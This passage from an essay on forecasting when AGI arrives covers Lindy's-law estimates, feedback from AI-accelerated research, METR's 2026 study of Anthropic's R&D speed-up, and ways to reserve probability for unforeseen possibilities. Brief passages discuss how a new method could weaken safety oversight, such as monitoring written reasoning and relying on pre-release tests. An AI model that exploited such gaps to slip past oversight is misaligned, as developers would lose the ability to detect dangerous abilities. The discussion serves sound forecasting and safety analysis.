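Many people who think AGI needs a new paradigm conclude that it must be far away. Alexander argues that this doesn't follow. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which the time something has already lasted is a guide to how much longer it will last. If the last comparable advance was a years ago, then

chance that the next one arrives within t years = t / (t + a)

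This follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the wait between two advances. Suppose a fraction f of the wait has passed, with every value of f from 0 to 1 equally likely. The whole wait is then a/f, and the remaining wait is shorter than t when f is greater than a/(a + t). The chance of that is 1 − a/(a + t), which equals t/(t + a).

The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as important as deep learning, the corresponding times are about five and 16 years. The rule can be applied to every branch of the tree:

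| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 67% |
| Transformers, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 31% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 20% |
| Networks with several layers, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 6% |

The answer depends mostly on which row one chooses, and the rule gives no basis for choosing. A critic who thinks researchers went wrong in 2017 gets a median of at most 16 years, while one who dates the mistake to 1967 gets 59. The list was also compiled in hindsight, so it may leave out a recent invention whose importance nobody has recognised yet.

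The rule also estimates when the next advance of a given size will come, but that advance may not be the one AGI requires. If only half of such advances would be enough for AGI, the 25% chance of an advance within three years becomes a roughly 13% chance of one that is enough.

The present is also probably not a random moment, because people are most likely to ask what comes next just after a breakthrough. In 2018, a year after the transformer, the rule would have given a 50% chance of a comparable advance by 2019 and an 89% chance by 2026. Alexander's list shows none in that period. One miss proves little, but the example shows that the rule gives a high probability of another advance soon after a breakthrough.

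A simple alternative is to assume that advances arrive at a constant average rate. Deep learning and the transformer make two in the 59 years since 1967, which implies a 10% chance of another within three years. Counting only the 16 years since 2010 raises the chance to 31%. Alexander's 25% is toward the top of this range. He himself defends something close to a constant rate, since he says that growing numbers of researchers tend to offset the increasing difficulty of discoveries, and if so, the time since the last advance should not affect the chance of another.

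Alexander expects the next advance to come sooner than his rule suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly. But most of them work on language models. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, has argued that excitement over language models set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years, because it drew people and money away from other ideas and made companies stop publishing. The number of people looking for a different method may therefore have grown much more slowly than the field.

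Turning a new method into a working system also takes time. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer. Alexander thinks the next delay would be much shorter, because most of those five years went into scaling up and companies now have the chips. The chance of a capable system within nine years would be 50% with no delay, 47% with a one-year delay and 31% with another five-year delay. A short delay is plausible for a method that runs well on existing chips, but less so for some possibilities that Genewein and colleagues mention, such as analog computing or chips modelled on neurons, which would need new hardware.

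Alexander's rule is therefore more useful as a reply to complacency than as a forecast. Reasonable versions of the calculation put the chance of a transformer-sized advance within three years at about 10 to 30%, which is too high to assume that a new paradigm, if one is needed, must be decades away. Byrnes believes one is needed, though he allows that he could be wrong, and says it will probably take 5 to 25 years.

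### Whether a new method would continue the old trend

Alexander also makes the bolder claim that a new method would probably take over where language models stop and improve at the same rate. Companies have little reason to gamble on other methods while scaling works. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried existing ideas before progress resumed. Extending today's trend would then give roughly the right date for AGI even if language models never reach it.

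The recent past offers some support. When gains from pretraining slowed, reasoning models became the main source of progress, and the trend steepened. But that was a small step on Alexander's tree. The transformer is a closer comparison. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage grew with computation, so its benefits appeared gradually.

This finding supports Alexander only if the next method is similar. Past researchers may have been lucky that one invention kept producing gains as computation grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the influence of such inventions as weak evidence against using past algorithmic progress to predict future progress. Genewein and colleagues take the more traditional view that most of the gains came from many small improvements, which would make the trend more robust.

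Byrnes doubts that the trend in algorithms would carry over to a brain-like method. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he lists three estimates of how long the computation needed for a given performance takes to halve, all between six and eight months. He considers the popular account, in which many improvements to language models add up over the years, somewhat misleading. To the extent it is true, he thinks the gains come from particular features of language models, especially their reliance on data and computation. A brain-like method would not share that reliance, so he sees no reason for it to improve at the same pace.

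Companies will also not widely adopt a new method until it can do something that language models can't. A chart of the best AI scores would therefore leave out the method's early progress. When the new method overtook language models, the chart might show only a change in slope, even if the method was improving ten times as fast. The lack of a sudden jump would not show that progress would continue at the old rate.

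Alexander's claim seems most likely to hold if the new method uses the same chips, data and engineers as language models, because shortages of these would still limit how fast AI improves. Most evolutions of the current method would use them, and perhaps a replacement for the transformer would too. Byrnes's claim is more plausible for a method that needs none of them, but nobody has shown that such a method can work. The old trend is a better central guess than a sudden leap, partly because large jumps are rare in other technologies, but it should have much wider error bars than a forecast that assumes no change of method.

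### What would lose force after a change of method

A new method would undermine some forecasts more than others. The scaling laws would need new constants and perhaps new formulas, because researchers fitted them to transformers. The estimate that models will complete month-long tasks by 2028 would lose its main support, since its doubling time comes from language models and the agents built on them. Limits on chip production would still matter if the new method needed large data centres, but not if Byrnes is right that ten chips are enough. Benchmarks would mostly still work, because anyone can give the same tasks to a system built differently.

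Forecasts about the spread of today's abilities would hardly change even if no language model ever became much more capable. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years.

Much of the evidence about safety depends more closely on the current method. Developers can read a reasoning model's written working for signs of bad intentions, but a new kind of system might not reason in words. Studies found that a few hundred harmless examples can reverse emergent misalignment, but the models tested had first learned from human text, and the finding may not apply to a system that learned from its own experience. Laws that single out models by training computation could fail to cover systems built with a new method. The European Union's AI Act presumes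 that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, which is 500 times Byrnes's estimate for a brain-like AI.

Even a fairly small change of method, such as letting a model keep learning after release, could weaken the important evidence that developers get from pre-release tests. They run these tests on the assumption that the model's parameters will stay the same afterward. A system that kept learning could fail a test of a dangerous ability and acquire that ability a month later. This could happen even if the system were still a transformer trained on text and its scores had stayed exactly on trend.

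## How AI that speeds up AI research makes forecasts unstable

A forecast can go badly wrong even if developers keep the present method and nobody invents anything unexpected. AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, so a better model can shorten the wait for the next one. A small error in estimating the strength of this feedback can grow into an error of years in the forecast. That strength is a known unknown that many forecasters have tried to estimate, but knowing that it matters doesn't help much if it can't be estimated from the available data.

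The extreme case is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. But the feedback starts well before humans leave the process, because AI also speeds up its own development when it helps researchers work faster.

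### A model with one uncertain number

Let S stand for the quality of AI software, measured so that S doubles when developers can train an equally good model with half the computation. A simple model of its growth is

(1/S) · dS/dt = g · S^φ

The left side is the proportional rate at which software improves. At the start, S is 1 and the rate is g. The power φ sets the strength of the feedback. If φ is zero, the rate never changes and every doubling takes equally long. If φ is positive, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and if it is negative, each takes longer. Solving the equation shows that every doubling takes 2^(−φ) times as long as the one before it, so n doublings take

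T₁ · (1 − 2^(−nφ)) / (1 − 2^(−φ))

where T₁ is the length of the first. When φ is zero, the total is simply n times T₁.

The estimates of algorithmic progress that Byrnes lists put one doubling at six to eight months. Taking seven months for the first, the model gives:

| φ | Length of the second doubling | Ten doublings, in multiples of the first | Ten doublings, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 6.1 months | 5.8 | 3.4 |
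| 0 | 7 months | 10 | 5.8 |
| −0.2 | 8.0 months | 20.2 | 11.8 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient and, depending on φ, take from a little over three years to almost twelve. But the first two doublings take about 13, 14 or 15 months on the three courses, and these one-month gaps are smaller than the two-month difference between published estimates of how long a single doubling takes. By the time the data could distinguish the courses, much of the three years or so that the fastest one takes would have passed.

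φ is hard to estimate because it is the difference between two larger effects. Better software speeds up research, say in proportion to S^a, and the easiest discoveries run out, which slows it in proportion to S^(−b). Then φ equals a − b. If a forecaster thinks that both are 0.6, but each could be off by 0.1, φ could be anywhere from −0.2 to +0.2. Nor does φ have to stay constant, since a should rise as AI takes over more of the research.

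The model cannot hold forever, because with φ at +0.2 it implies infinitely many doublings within about four and a half years, and some physical limit would stop progress before then. But the predicted courses diverge long before they become impossible.

The public record does not settle whether AI progress sped up once or keeps accelerating. On three of four measures, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress since 2023 has accelerated rather than followed a single straight line. The best fit was two straight lines, with the line for reasoning models roughly two to three times as steep as the line for other models. Several upward-bending curves also fitted individual measures well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. Two straight lines would suggest that reasoning models raised the pace once, whereas a curve that keeps bending upward would suggest feedback from AI into AI research.

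### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much feedback there is in practice comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff examined Anthropic's research and development (R&D) from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training computation and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

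METR's main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

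The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data were analyzed, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores understated what its models could do, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the first reason is right, some of the apparent acceleration comes from a baseline that was too low.

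METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. 80,000 Hours says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Staff told METR that AI mainly helps human researchers and rarely contributes on its own, though there were signs that this could soon change.

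These conclusions went against METR's starting assumptions. Discoveries tend to get harder and progress depends heavily on computation, so METR had thought a company would probably need a remarkable increase in its other inputs to speed up noticeably. Its staff still disagree, though most of those who worked on the project support the estimate of twice the old pace.

Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computation between capabilities and safety. One METR employee had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the employee's work. METR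 could publicly describe the measure behind the 1.9 figure, but the 80% figure is an expert judgment about causes that readers have to take mostly on trust.

Even if both numbers are right, we can't work out φ from them, because a speedup seen over one year could come from either continuing feedback or a single lasting boost. Suppose that Anthropic's software went through three doublings during the year, and that feedback alone doubled the pace of progress. Then 2^(3φ) is 2, so φ is one third, and the next ten doublings take only 4.4 times as long as the first of them. But if Anthropic's staff got a single lasting boost when they adopted AI agents for coding, φ could be zero, and the ten doublings would take ten times as long as the first. If the first takes three and a half months, all ten would take about 15 months with the feedback and 35 without it.

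### How one report moved a forecast

Five days after METR published its study, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's estimates imply a pace of progress 1.7 times the historical one because of AI alone, which is about 80% of a doubling on a log scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Their model's previous forecasts were less than three months old, and even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be this fast in November 2026.

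They stress that speeding up all progress by 1.7 times takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. At the earlier growth rates, with computation growing fourfold a year and algorithms improving threefold, algorithms supply about 44% of progress, measured in doublings. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.6 times as fast as before to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

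The forecast concerns a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Several methods contributed to the new forecast:

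| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed gained per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
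| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic and several depend on the same recent acceleration. The February date also depends on assumptions about earlier months. When the forecasters also required the model to match a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026, it gave later dates, because runs that reach 1.7 in November usually grow faster than that.

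The last method keeps the model's original assumptions and discards the runs that don't match METR's figure. This correction is sensible if only the model's parameters were wrong. If its structure was wrong, the remaining runs may have matched the figure for the wrong reasons. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research judgment of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

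Lifland and colleagues tried changing the model's parameters and structure but reached no strong conclusion about what had gone wrong. One of their main candidate explanations involves coding systems that come close to full automation without reaching it. They also infer that each additional point on Epoch's index has recently sped up research by a larger factor than earlier points did. A model that treated this factor as constant would miss such a change until after it had happened. They call the work highly preliminary and published it quickly because they considered the subject urgent.

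### Forecasters who were less surprised

The acceleration did not surprise everyone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi made only minor changes to his views and was more surprised that METR had not expected it. He notes that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had thought closely about the question, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt's range is more useful for judging forecasts than a later statement that the result was unsurprising, because anyone can compare his range with METR's estimate.

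Others had raised the possibility in the spring, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* asked whether the model's scores marked a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was close to METR's trend, but Mythos's index score suggested a time horizon of about six hours at 80% success. That would have been six months of progress in two, and Todd called it a key result to watch. METR then measured about three hours. A forecaster relying on this test would have had some reason to doubt that a lasting acceleration had begun, though Anthropic's internal scores later pointed to one.

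The acceleration was therefore a known unknown for people who followed the subject, and most of them underestimated its probability. Feedback loops are also hard to forecast from their early stages. Six months before METR's study, for example, a 1.2-times speed-up would have been hard to distinguish from noise.

### Reasons to expect slower progress

Employees' reports suggest far more acceleration than METR found. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and faster individuals do not necessarily make a faster company (Infobae's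 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poor framing. Self-reports can also be wrong, as in METR's own trial, where programmers thought AI had helped them when it had slowed them down.

Anthropic also reported in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Employees report a larger gain, 12-fold, while the models improved about twice as fast. The gains seem to shrink as one moves from individual work to its results.

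Bottlenecks can explain the difference without anyone having misreported. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI speeds up half of the work 12-fold, the whole process goes only 1.8 times as fast, because people still have to do the other half or wait for it. Even infinitely fast AI could only double the overall speed. This is the strongest reason to doubt that today's acceleration will continue. But a bottleneck can also delay acceleration without preventing it. If AI came to speed up 90% of the work 12-fold, the whole process would go 5.7 times as fast. A forecaster who saw only the 1.8-fold speedup could wrongly conclude that the limit was permanent.

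Computation is the most discussed bottleneck. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which computation limits what better algorithms can do. In that case, a million AI researchers could find excellent algorithms and still have to wait for new data centres. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and they need many to test ideas that work only on large models.

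METR found no evidence that algorithms, data or computation for training and experiments would become significant bottlenecks in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this, because its view changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the details. METR and 80,000 Hours could both be right, because the limits on chip production that 80,000 Hours describes would mostly take effect after 2028. An intelligence explosion in 2027 would begin before those limits matter, but slower feedback would run into them.

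METR also warns that AECI could exaggerate the acceleration because it measures mainly tasks that are easy to verify. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. But METR lists reasons that its estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again and evidence that the index has sometimes understated real effects. Naam's reading of OpenAI's internal data points the other way, but it concerns whole research tasks at a different company, so he and METR could both be right. If they are, models are improving quickly on tests while research that resists automation still holds the company back.

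Companies can also slow the loop deliberately. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day pause between training a model and using it to train the next, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for frontier models (Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026)). If a new generation takes six weeks, a 14-day pause lengthens the cycle by a third and a 90-day wait makes it about three times as long. The effect would be smaller if researchers could do useful work with older models during the pause. A forecast that assumes no slowdown could be wrong because companies decide to pause, and publishing the forecast could help bring about that decision.

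### Models that outsiders cannot see

Outside forecasters mostly extrapolate from the scores of released models, but companies use their newest models before the public can. According to Rediff, Michael Sellitto, an Anthropic policy executive, said in December that the leading companies' internal models can be weeks, and occasionally a couple of months, ahead of public knowledge. METR's study covered three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. All three were better than any public model, according to 80,000 Hours.

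METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, up from the 1.7 that Anthropic had reported when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer internal models. Those models' scores made it much harder to argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of progress had not otherwise changed. As thezvi notes, someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

A fixed delay also causes larger errors as progress speeds up. If time horizons double every four months, figures that are two months old understate the current horizon by a factor of about 1.4. If horizons double every two months, the factor is two. Delays matter even more for detecting a change of slope, because a forecaster needs results from several models after the change to distinguish it from noise. And if companies hold their best models back for longer, public scores could level off while internal progress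 accelerates.

Published statements cannot fully replace the scores. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. In a private version of the report, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

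The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty, but it has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy because the company had set an early-warning threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

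Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, and promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said that the model had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones (Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

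Access to internal data does not guarantee early warning either. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ* that Anthropic admitted, in an earlier version of the same prospectus, that it had noticed a significant acceleration in its own development only after it happened.

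## Giving probability to possibilities not yet thought of

A forecasting model assigns probabilities only to futures that its structure allows. The AI Futures model, for example, gave less than a 4% chance to the pace of progress that METR's figures implied three months later. A forecaster who knows this can happen has to decide how much probability to reserve for what the model leaves out.

The probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities can't add up to more than one, so if those on a forecaster's list already add up to one, anything missing from the list has a probability of zero. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities when evidence arrives, multiplies the old probability by some factor, so no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

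It is easy to list the outcomes completely, since AGI must arrive before 2030, later or never. The trouble is with the causes. A forecast that reasons from causes has the form

P(AGI by 2030) = Σ P(AGI by 2030 | course) · P(course) + P(AGI by 2030 | unlisted) · P(unlisted)

where the sum runs over the courses of events on the forecaster's list. Many forecasts leave out the last term. Several methods can help to fill it in, but each needs some number that the forecaster has to guess.

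### Allowing for a wrong model

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. One in a thousand is also a low estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers aren't bad enough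 to retract.

The same formula works for AI. Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident that a model is right. The model gives some event a 4% chance, and the forecaster would give it 25% if the model were wrong. The total is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 25% = 8.2%, about double the model's figure. If the event then happens, the forecaster's confidence in the model should fall to 3.2/8.2, or 39%. Someone who only adjusts the model's parameters to fit the surprise doesn't lower their confidence in the model as they should.

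Ord and colleagues estimate how far to trust an argument by dividing it into a background theory, a model derived from the theory, and calculations. In an AI forecast, these might be the idea that computation drives progress, an equation for how strongly it does so, and the code that solves the equation. If the probabilities that each part is good enough are 95%, 90% and 95%, multiplying them gives an 81% chance that all three are. Even the calculations deserve some doubt, since a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

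The correction matters most for extreme estimates. If a forecaster trusts a model at 80% and would otherwise say 40%, a model estimate of 50% becomes 48%. With the same trust, a forecaster who would otherwise say 30% lowers a model's estimate of a 98% chance of AGI by 2030 to 84%. Likewise, an argument that language models can never reach AGI reduces the probability to zero only for someone certain that the argument is sound.

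The formula's weakness is P(X | not A), because it is hard to say what will happen if a model is wrong in some unspecified way. In the example, the forecaster chose 25% by judgment, and choosing 5% or 60% instead would change the total to 4.2% or 15.2%. A second model helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first one's, and most AI forecasts rely on much the same data.

### Reserving a catch-all

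The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in *Scientific Inference* (1970) that scientists add a "catch-all" to their list of hypotheses, namely that none of the others is true. A forecaster who gives the catch-all a probability c multiplies the other probabilities by 1 − c so that the total is still one.

The catch-all is difficult to update when evidence arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to the current trend continuing, 30% to a slowdown and 10% to the catch-all. Then a new model is released that represents two years' progress in three months. The forecaster thinks this had a 5% chance if the trend continued and a 1% chance in a slowdown. Bayes' rule also requires its chance under the catch-all, which is undefined because the catch-all doesn't specify what would happen. The catch-all's probability rises to 60% if the forecaster picks 50% for that chance, but falls to 3% if the forecaster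 picks 1%.

Wesley Salmon, another philosopher, argued in 1990 that supplying this number would require predicting the future course of science, which Popper had said was impossible. He recommended comparing only the hypotheses on the list. In the example, the trend goes from twice to ten times as probable as the slowdown, whatever one assumes about the catch-all. This helps in choosing between the two but does not give the probability of AGI by 2030.

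People also tend to give the catch-all too little probability. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". For another group, the researchers removed several of the main causes, which should have raised that share to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. People mostly failed to notice what was missing even though they knew about cars, and someone forecasting AGI has never had a complete list of the possibilities.

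### Counting the kinds seen only once

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the chance of something new from data. Alan Turing devised a method for this during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is

P(the next observation is of a new kind) ≈ n₁ / N

where N is the number of observations so far and n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If a naturalist has caught 200 butterflies, and 20 of the species in the net appear only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 10%.

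Any of the 200 butterflies could have been the last one caught. It would then have belonged to a species not yet seen only if no other butterfly in the sample shared its species, which is true of 20 of the 200.

The method needs many independent observations from a source that stays the same, and AI's history provides neither. Alexander's family tree of methods has six advances, from neural networks to reasoning models. If each is its own kind, the estimated probability that the next advance will be a new kind, n₁/N, is 6/6, or certainty. Sorting them into network designs and training methods makes the estimate zero, because both kinds then occur more than once. Six advances are too few to favour either way of sorting. They also build on one another, so they are not independent.

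Good–Turing estimation is more promising for frequent events. If a developer logs 1,000 failures of an AI agent, and 30 types occur only once, about 3% of the next failures should be of types not yet in the log. But this holds only while the model and its uses stay the same, so the developer would have to start counting again with every release. The estimate also doesn't distinguish harmless new failures from catastrophic ones.

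### Making room for a discovery

Once someone thinks of a new possibility, it needs a probability, and the others have to shrink. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed a rule for this that they called "reverse Bayesianism". For any two of the old possibilities A and B,

P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

Adding a new possibility therefore reduces the probability of each existing one by the same proportion. Suppose a researcher in 2024 thinks that training a model on insecure code has a 75% chance of only making its code worse and a 25% chance of also weakening its refusals. A colleague suggests that the model might become hostile in general, and the researcher gives this a 10% chance. The rule reduces the other two probabilities to 67.5% and 22.5%, so the first outcome is still three times as likely as the second. The rule does not determine whether 10% was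 the right probability for the new possibility.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that the ratio should sometimes change too. In their example, a man sees his partner, who had said she was working late, go into his best friend's house, and becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Another friend points out that they may be planning his surprise birthday party. He had not thought of this possibility, and it makes an affair less likely relative to the two simply being friends. The researcher's ratio of three to one should likewise fall, because if narrow training can change a model's character in general, it is also more likely to weaken refusals.

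A defender of the rule could reply that the evidence the friend supplied along with the idea changed the ratio. But discoveries in AI also usually bring new evidence along with new ideas. The rule therefore seems a reasonable starting point for a forecaster who hears of a new method or obstacle and has not yet worked out what else it affects.

### Widening intervals according to one's record

Forecasters can also leave the causes alone and correct for how often they have been wrong. If errors follow a bell curve, the factor by which to widen an interval is

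k = z(stated) / z(achieved)

where z(q) is the number of standard deviations on either side of the middle that contain a share q of cases. Suppose someone's 80% intervals have contained the truth only half the time. Then k is 1.28/0.67, or 1.9. If their new 80% interval for AGI runs from 3 to 12 years from now, a factor of two on either side of 6 years, the corrected one runs from about 1.6 to 22 years.

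This method accounts for causes nobody has listed. If a forecast of scores on the MATH benchmark was wrong because the forecaster had not thought of written reasoning, it counts as a miss like any other.

Adjusting the width of intervals to match a forecaster's past hit rate requires a long record. If five of ten past intervals contained the truth, the forecaster's real hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%, and the right correction could be anywhere from none to more than fivefold. Forecasts about AI also tend to fail together, because one trend moving faster than expected can make dozens of them wrong. In recent scored exercises, errors on each kind of question have mostly been in one direction, so forecasters may need to shift their intervals as well as widen them.

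### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known attempt to put a full probability distribution on the arrival of advanced AI is the "biological anchors" model. Ajeya Cotra published it in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It concerns transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects are as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. According to the summary in *Biological Anchors*, a post by Scott Alexander, and his later review, the model works roughly as follows:

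1. Estimate how much computation the human brain performs.
2. Estimate how much it would take to train a neural network of that size with the methods of 2020.
3. Reduce this requirement each year as algorithms improve.
4. Estimate when falling prices and rising budgets will make it affordable.

The brain is one of several anchors. Another, at the high end, is all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them, and the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

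If R is the required computation, C is what the largest projects can afford today and g is the yearly growth factor of effective compute, the wait is

years = log(R/C) / log(g)

Cotra tried to allow for methods that nobody had listed by treating each anchor as standing for a broad range of "unknown unknown" paths of similar difficulty, as well as the path she described. In effect, she divided a catch-all hypothesis among her listed ones. This avoids the undefined term in Bayes' rule, but only by assuming that unlisted methods need about as much computation as listed ones.

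### The dispute over the anchors

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that the date of AGI depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much hardware AGI requires at that level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody predicts AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, so the amount of computation the brain does is no better a guide to when AGI will arrive.

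Yudkowsky also denies that a forecaster's errors are equally likely in both directions. Around 2006, someone calculated that AGI would take as much computation as the evolution of the brain, some 10⁴³ operations. Yudkowsky says this was predictably too high, even for someone who didn't know which method would replace blind search, because researchers look for methods that need less computation and rarely forget the ones they find. He doesn't think wide intervals solve the problem, and says that averaging several versions of the wrong calculation still tells people very little.

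*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* also includes a test. If better algorithms halve the computation required every two or three years, researchers should be able to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, using only pre-2017 methods and about twice the computation. Yudkowsky doubted they could, and Gundlach and colleagues' later estimates of the transformer's advantage over older designs support his doubt.

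Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that the model was never meant to find the most likely date. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees that developers will almost certainly not build AI the way the model supposes. But once they can afford to do it by brute force, someone will probably have succeeded either that way or more cheaply. The model therefore gives a soft limit on how late AI is likely to arrive. He combined it with informal judgment to reach these figures:

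| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

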